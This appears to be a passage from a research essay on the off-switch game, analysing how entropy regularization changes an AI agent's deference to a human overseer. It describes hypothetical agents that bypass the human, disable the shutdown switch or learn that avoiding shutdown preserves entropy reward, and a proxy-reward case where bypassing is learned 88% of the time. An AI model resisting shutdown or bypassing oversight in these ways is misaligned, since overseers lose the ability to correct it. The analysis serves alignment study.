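Entropy can also weaken existing deference. With a perfect human, the uncertain robot values waiting at 0.8 and acting at 0.4. At τ = 0.1, it still bypasses the human in 1.8% of decisions. Over 100 such decisions, it has an 84% chance of doing so at least once, which may be enough if it uses the opportunity to disable the switch. Always taking the most likely action would be safer here, because that action is to wait.

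Counting entropy as reward also gives a robot an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can't collect any more of that reward afterwards. With τ = 0.01, another 1,000 steps of 50/50 choices add 6.9 in entropy reward. The uncertain robot expects the human to switch it off 20% of the time, so by waiting it loses an expected 1.4 of this reward, more than the 0.4 it gains from the human's judgement. An entropy bonus that is left out of the return doesn't create this incentive.

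Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't supply the missing doubt about the reward function either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if an agent can't learn anything more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average of the possible reward functions was the true one. Adding an entropy term doesn't change that.

Entropy regularization could help indirectly by keeping the agent deferring some of the time, so that it can learn that deferring earns more reward. Suppose an agent trains on repeated rounds of the off-switch game, where its plans are sometimes good and sometimes bad, the human can tell which, and the reward reflects each plan's true value. Waiting for the human's decision earns 0.8 on average, and acting without it earns 0.4. An agent that has settled on acting almost never discovers this, while one that still waits in a tenth of its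 attempts soon does. Randomness can also make an agent less reliable at resisting shutdown. If disabling the switch takes 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds only about 12% of the time, though training may make it more precise if success earns enough reward.

This depends on the reward being correct in the cases where the human intervenes. If a proxy reward gives every plan a value of 1, bypassing the human earns 1 and waiting earns only 0.8, because the human stops the bad plans. At τ = 0.1, the agent learns to bypass the human 88% of the time, and the extra exploration helps it discover sooner that bypassing earns more.
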